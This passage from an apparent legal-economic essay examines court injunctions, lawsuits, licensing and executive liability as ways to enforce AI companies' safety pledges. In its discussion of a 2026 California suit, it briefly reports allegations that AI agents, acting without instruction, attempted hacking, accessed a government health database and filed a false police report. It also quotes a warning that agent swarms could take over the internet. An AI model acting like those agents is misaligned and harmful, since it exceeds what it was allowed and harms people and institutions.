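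Damages for a broken pledge follow a liability rule, because the company may break its promise if it pays. An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, follows a property rule, so its holder can agree to drop it for money. In the earlier race between two companies, releasing an untested model would raise one company's earnings from $10 billion to $19 billion and cost its rival $8 billion. If the rival held an injunction against the release, both companies would gain if it dropped the injunction for $8.5 billion. The public would still bear an expected loss of $5 billion. The injunction protects the public only if its holder refuses such deals or a judge can block them.

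### Harm that money cannot repair

Courts traditionally grant an injunction only when damages would be an inadequate remedy. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* lists three things for judges to consider: how hard the loss would be to prove, whether money could buy a suitable substitute, and whether the plaintiff could collect damages. A plaintiff's case for an injunction is therefore stronger when full compensation is unlikely, whether because the company has too few assets, insurance won't cover the loss, the law limits damages, or the courts might not survive the disaster.

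The harder task is to show that the harm is coming. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar off California because it could injure whales. The US Supreme Court held that anyone who wants a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case is over, must show four things:

- they are likely to win the case;
- without the order they are likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award could not undo;
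- the balance of hardships favours them;
- the order is in the public interest.

The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, and the Supreme Court said this was not enough. It also found that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to whales. AI developers would probably make a similar argument about competition with China.

Suppose a company breaks the pledge from the earlier examples, creating a 1% yearly risk of a $1,000 billion disaster. If the case takes two years, the chance of a disaster in that time is about 2%. The expected harm is about $20 billion, but a 2% chance is not "likely". The cumulative chance would not pass 50% until the 69th year.

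Some judges would take the size of the harm into account. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Supreme Court of Illinois ordered a company to close a chemical-waste site that state regulators had approved and to dig up the waste, largely because of the harm it expected in future. The court thought the harm highly probable, but one judge wrote separately that courts should require a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe. His approach suits catastrophic risk much better than *Winter* does, but it would need a minimum probability. Otherwise, people could stop almost any activity by describing a severe enough disaster.

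### An order to keep a promise to pause

Specific performance is a court order to do what a contract requires. It is available only if there is an enforceable promise, which few AI pledges contain. A court might order it if, for example, a developer had promised in a contract with the government not to start any training run above a stated size until an outside auditor approved its safeguards.

A court could enforce that promise fairly easily, because it only forbids something. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), the opera singer Johanna Wagner had agreed to sing at one London theatre and nowhere else, then accepted a better offer from another. The English court ordered her not to sing elsewhere, though it would not order her to sing at the first theatre. Similarly, a judge could enforce a pause without telling anyone how to do research.

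A promise to keep risk acceptable is much harder to enforce by court order. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), a supermarket had promised in its lease to stay open but closed because it was losing money. The House of Lords refused to order it to reopen, partly because judges might have had to rule repeatedly on whether it was running the shop properly. An order to maintain "adequate" safeguards would invite the same disputes.

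A court order to keep a voluntary commitment can last no longer than the commitment itself. Even if a court considered Anthropic's old pledge to pause to be legally binding, it could not enforce the pledge after a valid withdrawal.

A pause that competitors promised each other might also be illegal. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit by four paying users of the companies' chatbots. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly on 12 September, when rival leaders publicly responded to Amodei's essay on pacing AI development. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Financial Express' *AI antitrust lawsuit* reports their argument that, instead of agreeing with each other, the companies could ask the government for safety rules or an antitrust exemption. If the plaintiffs are right,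 no court would order the companies to honour such an agreement.

### The suit to freeze new models

On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California court in San Francisco. They asked for an order that would apply regardless of what the companies had promised. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that they want the court to immediately bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. The order would also forbid work on AI built to keep improving itself without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*.

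California's unfair competition law lets courts forbid unfair business practices, but private plaintiffs can't use it to claim damages. The nonprofits argue that the companies have violated three of the state's public policies, which Athrappully lists as promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing businesses from creating a public nuisance, and protecting computers from unauthorised access. The nuisance theory covers both past incidents and the threat of future harm, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs also cite the California law that stops developers from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy, since many of the incidents involved agents that nobody had told to attack anything.

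Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the AI companies and their leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". It also quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, which is close to an admission that money would be an inadequate remedy. Courts generally admit a company's own statements as evidence against it.

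Some statements are more useful than others. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the plaintiffs also rely on Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". The man who sued OpenAI in Hawaii used the same remark and conceded in Scientific American that Altman was probably joking. Amodei's 25% falls short of "likely", and he was estimating how the whole technology would turn out, not what one company's next model would do before a trial. His September essay is closer to what a judge needs, although it too describes only what AI might be able to do. As Financial Express quotes it, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

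*Winter* binds only federal courts. California judges weigh both the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. That more generous test should help the nonprofits, but it doesn't close the gap between the harm they can show is likely and the order they want. They can show that smaller incidents are likely, because several have happened. The complaint mentions an attempt to hack a university's digital library, access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. A judge could address those with a narrower order, such as one keeping agents under test off the internet. Only the catastrophe justifies a freeze on all more capable models, and it is much harder to prove likely.

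As reported, the suit's legal theory doesn't depend on the companies having broken a pledge, or even having made one. The plaintiffs reject self-regulation, writing in a passage that Claims Journal quotes that no other industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products".

Pledges may help the defendants more. Defendants could argue that California's legislature, in SB 53, chose to let developers train powerful models as long as they publish safety frameworks and follow them. A company that has voluntarily stopped training can also argue that no order is necessary. In its reply to Florida's request for an injunction, OpenAI pointed to its own pause and asked for standards that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". A judge might reasonably doubt a pause that the company can end whenever it likes. A consent order could settle the matter, since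 the company would agree to the pause and the court could punish it for breaking the agreement. The voluntary promise would then be binding even though the public gave nothing in exchange for it.

None of the companies had responded in substance when news outlets reported the suit. OpenAI's defence in Hawaii suggests what they might argue. According to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), OpenAI argued that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, and that the court would have to weigh competing interests across society. The new suit did not seek to shut down existing chatbots, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. In mid-November no order restricted the five companies, and Florida's request was also still pending.

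### Who may sue, and what a judge can supervise

Federal courts have turned away several suits of this kind. In 2023 a group of internet users asked a court to freeze OpenAI's products and development until, among other things, an independent council could approve their uses (Courthouse News, *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*). In a similar case the next year, a judge told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting" and dismissed their complaint about AI's risks to humanity.

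That line reappears in the ruling on Tamlyn Hunt's suit to ban ChatGPT from Hawaii until OpenAI adopted safety measures. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held that Hunt lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because the dangers he described were too speculative and threatened him no more than any other resident. The court added that an order against OpenAI would not remove those dangers, because similar companies could still operate in Hawaii. It let him amend his complaint. Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reports that the amended complaint again sought an injunction and that OpenAI again argued that future harms do not count as an injury.

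Courts have applied the same reasoning to the risk of global catastrophe. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop US support for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In 2010 an appeals court held that the remaining claimant's fear was speculative, and that an order against the US government would not stop the collider because a European organisation ran it.

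The November plaintiffs chose a better court, because federal standing rules don't apply in California's courts, though the state's unfair competition law still requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation meets this requirement if it diverts staff time, not counting work on the lawsuit, to respond to a practice that threatens its mission. The nonprofits say they have done this. They also sued more defendants, five leading developers, which weakens the objection that a defendant's rivals would carry on.

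A court-ordered freeze on American developers would not stop developers abroad. An injunction binds an American company wherever it trains its models, but a Chinese developer with no staff or property in the United States could ignore it. A judge would have to ask whether a freeze would reduce the danger or only change which company creates it. That depends partly on how far behind the foreign developers are and how much they learn from the American leaders.

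Supervision would also be difficult. A new model may be better at mathematics and worse at hacking, so a judge would need a definition of "more capable". A limit on computing operations is easier to check, but companies can improve a model without a larger training run. Judges can get help from technical experts. When Microsoft settled its antitrust case in 2002, the court's order created a committee of three software experts who could inspect the company's source code. A similar panel could watch large training runs, but would struggle to decide whether research on making models safer also made them more capable.

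A plaintiff may also need money to get a temporary injunction. California generally requires anyone who wins one to guarantee payment of the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If a six-week delay cost each of five companies $200 million, the guarantee could reach $1 billion, far more than most nonprofits could raise. Public bodies are exempt, so state attorneys general are better placed to ask for such orders.

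### When a company disobeys

A company that defies an injunction is in contempt of court, and the usual punishment is a fine. The company's ability to pay therefore still matters, but it is less of an obstacle here. Like an agreed payment for breach, the fine can fall due before anyone is hurt, and a judge can raise it until the company obeys. If breaking the order earns a company $5 billion a year, a fine of $14 million a day removes the gain, provided the court learns of the violation immediately.

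Fines work only on a defendant the court can reach. After Google refused to restore Russian broadcasters' YouTube channels, Russian courts imposed fines that kept doubling. By October 2024 they had reportedly grown to about 2 undecillion roubles (a 2 followed by 36 zeros), far more money than exists. American courts also face procedural limits. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the US Supreme Court threw out $52 million in contempt fines against a union because the fines were criminal punishments and the union had not had a jury trial.

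Judges can also jail people for contempt, regardless of their assets. H. Beatty Chadwick, a Pennsylvania lawyer, spent 14 years in prison for refusing to hand over $2.5 million that a divorce court believed he had hidden. Although a company can't be jailed, a judge can jail executives who know of an order and help the company break it.

### Liability compared with regulation

An injunction requires someone to sue and a judge to rule on the facts of one dispute. A legislature can instead require precautions from every developer in advance. Shavell compared regulation with liability in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that regulation has an advantage when companies could not pay for the harm they might do or might escape a lawsuit, while liability is favored when companies know more than officials about the risks and precautions. Liability is also usually cheaper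 to run, because courts act only after harm has occurred, while regulators have to check everyone.

For a catastrophe, the companies' limited assets and their chance of escaping suit are both strong reasons to prefer regulation. Administrative costs matter little when only a handful of developers need checking. The main argument for liability is that companies may know better than regulators which precautions work. In the earlier example, a strictly liable company with $150 billion protected its model weights but dropped outside testing and slower releases, so a regulator could usefully require both. But if officials believe slower releases cut the yearly risk by 0.10 percentage points and the true figure is 0.01, the company must spend $0.9 billion a year to prevent $0.1 billion of expected harm.

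A company that bore the whole loss would avoid that mistake because it would compare the real cost with the real benefit. A company that can't pay for the disaster lacks that reason to use what it knows. Shavell concluded that the two methods often work best together, with regulation setting a minimum and liability encouraging companies to do more where they know it would help. SB 53 uses some of the companies' knowledge by making them write the rules they must follow, but this also lets them write weak ones.

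### Licences

A regulator that can only fine violators faces the same limits as a court. A licence requirement prevents the company from starting until the regulator agrees. It also reverses the burden of proof, because a plaintiff seeking an injunction must show that disaster is likely, whereas a licence applicant must show that its system is safe enough. A 1% risk of disaster would be a good reason to refuse a licence, even though it would never meet the *Winter* test for an injunction.

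In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the official who reviewed the application, could withhold approval without proving that the drug was dangerous. She was not satisfied with the safety evidence and kept asking for more. While the application was still pending, doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects.

A licensing authority could make a developer's own pledges conditions of the licence and refuse to approve the next training run if the developer had broken them. This would spare existing customers, who would be hurt if the authority revoked the licence for a model already in use.

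The main objection is that officials may not know what evidence to ask for. Kelsey could demand accepted kinds of clinical data, but experts don't agree on what would show that an advanced AI system is safe. Refusing a useful model also causes harm that is hard to see. If the model in the earlier example is worth $6 billion a year, a six-month review costs about $3 billion. The review is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of a $1,000 billion disaster by at least 0.3 percentage points. Established companies may also welcome rules that newcomers can't afford to meet. Finally, a developer could avoid review by training in secret or in another country.

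### Holding executives personally responsible

Shavell argued in 1985 that the law should prefer fines to prison where fines are enough to deter, because a fine only moves money while prison leaves everyone worse off. Prison becomes worthwhile when the offender has too little money, the gain is large, or the chance of being caught is low. Suppose an executive's shares would rise by $300 million if a company skipped its promised tests and won a race. If the chance of conviction were 50%, a fine would have to be at least $600 million to deter the executive. An executive who owns $400 million couldn't pay that much, but might still be deterred by a prison sentence.

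Plaintiffs already name AI executives in civil suits. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs wants a court to hold Altman personally liable, and music publishers have sued Amodei and his co-founder Benjamin Mann over pirated song lyrics, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026). But civil damages may not hurt an executive much because, unlike a prison sentence, they can fall on someone else. Companies insure their officers and, under the law of Delaware, where many are incorporated, can often reimburse those who acted in good faith.

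American law sometimes punishes executives for dangers they failed to prevent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 over rats in a warehouse because he had the authority to correct the problem. Don Blankenship, who ran Massey Energy when its West Virginia mine exploded, was sentenced to a year in prison for conspiring to break mine safety rules. The jury acquitted him of the more serious charges, which included deceiving investors about safety.

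The case against Blankenship depended on specific safety rules that prosecutors could show he had conspired to break, and a vague pledge contains no such rules. Chief executives of listed American companies must certify their financial reports and face up to 20 years in prison if they wilfully certify a false one. A statute could similarly require an AI executive to certify before each release that the company had carried out the tests it promised. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the executive had lied about the tests, rather than that the model was dangerous.

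There are good reasons to keep such a crime narrow. Executives who could go to prison for an honest misjudgement might refuse useful projects, avoid learning about problems, or leave safety decisions to a subordinate who could take the blame. Prosecutors must also prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so the chance of punishment may be lower than in a civil case. And an executive who believes that a worse rival will otherwise win may accept the risk of prison, just as some would accept the risk of the disaster itself.
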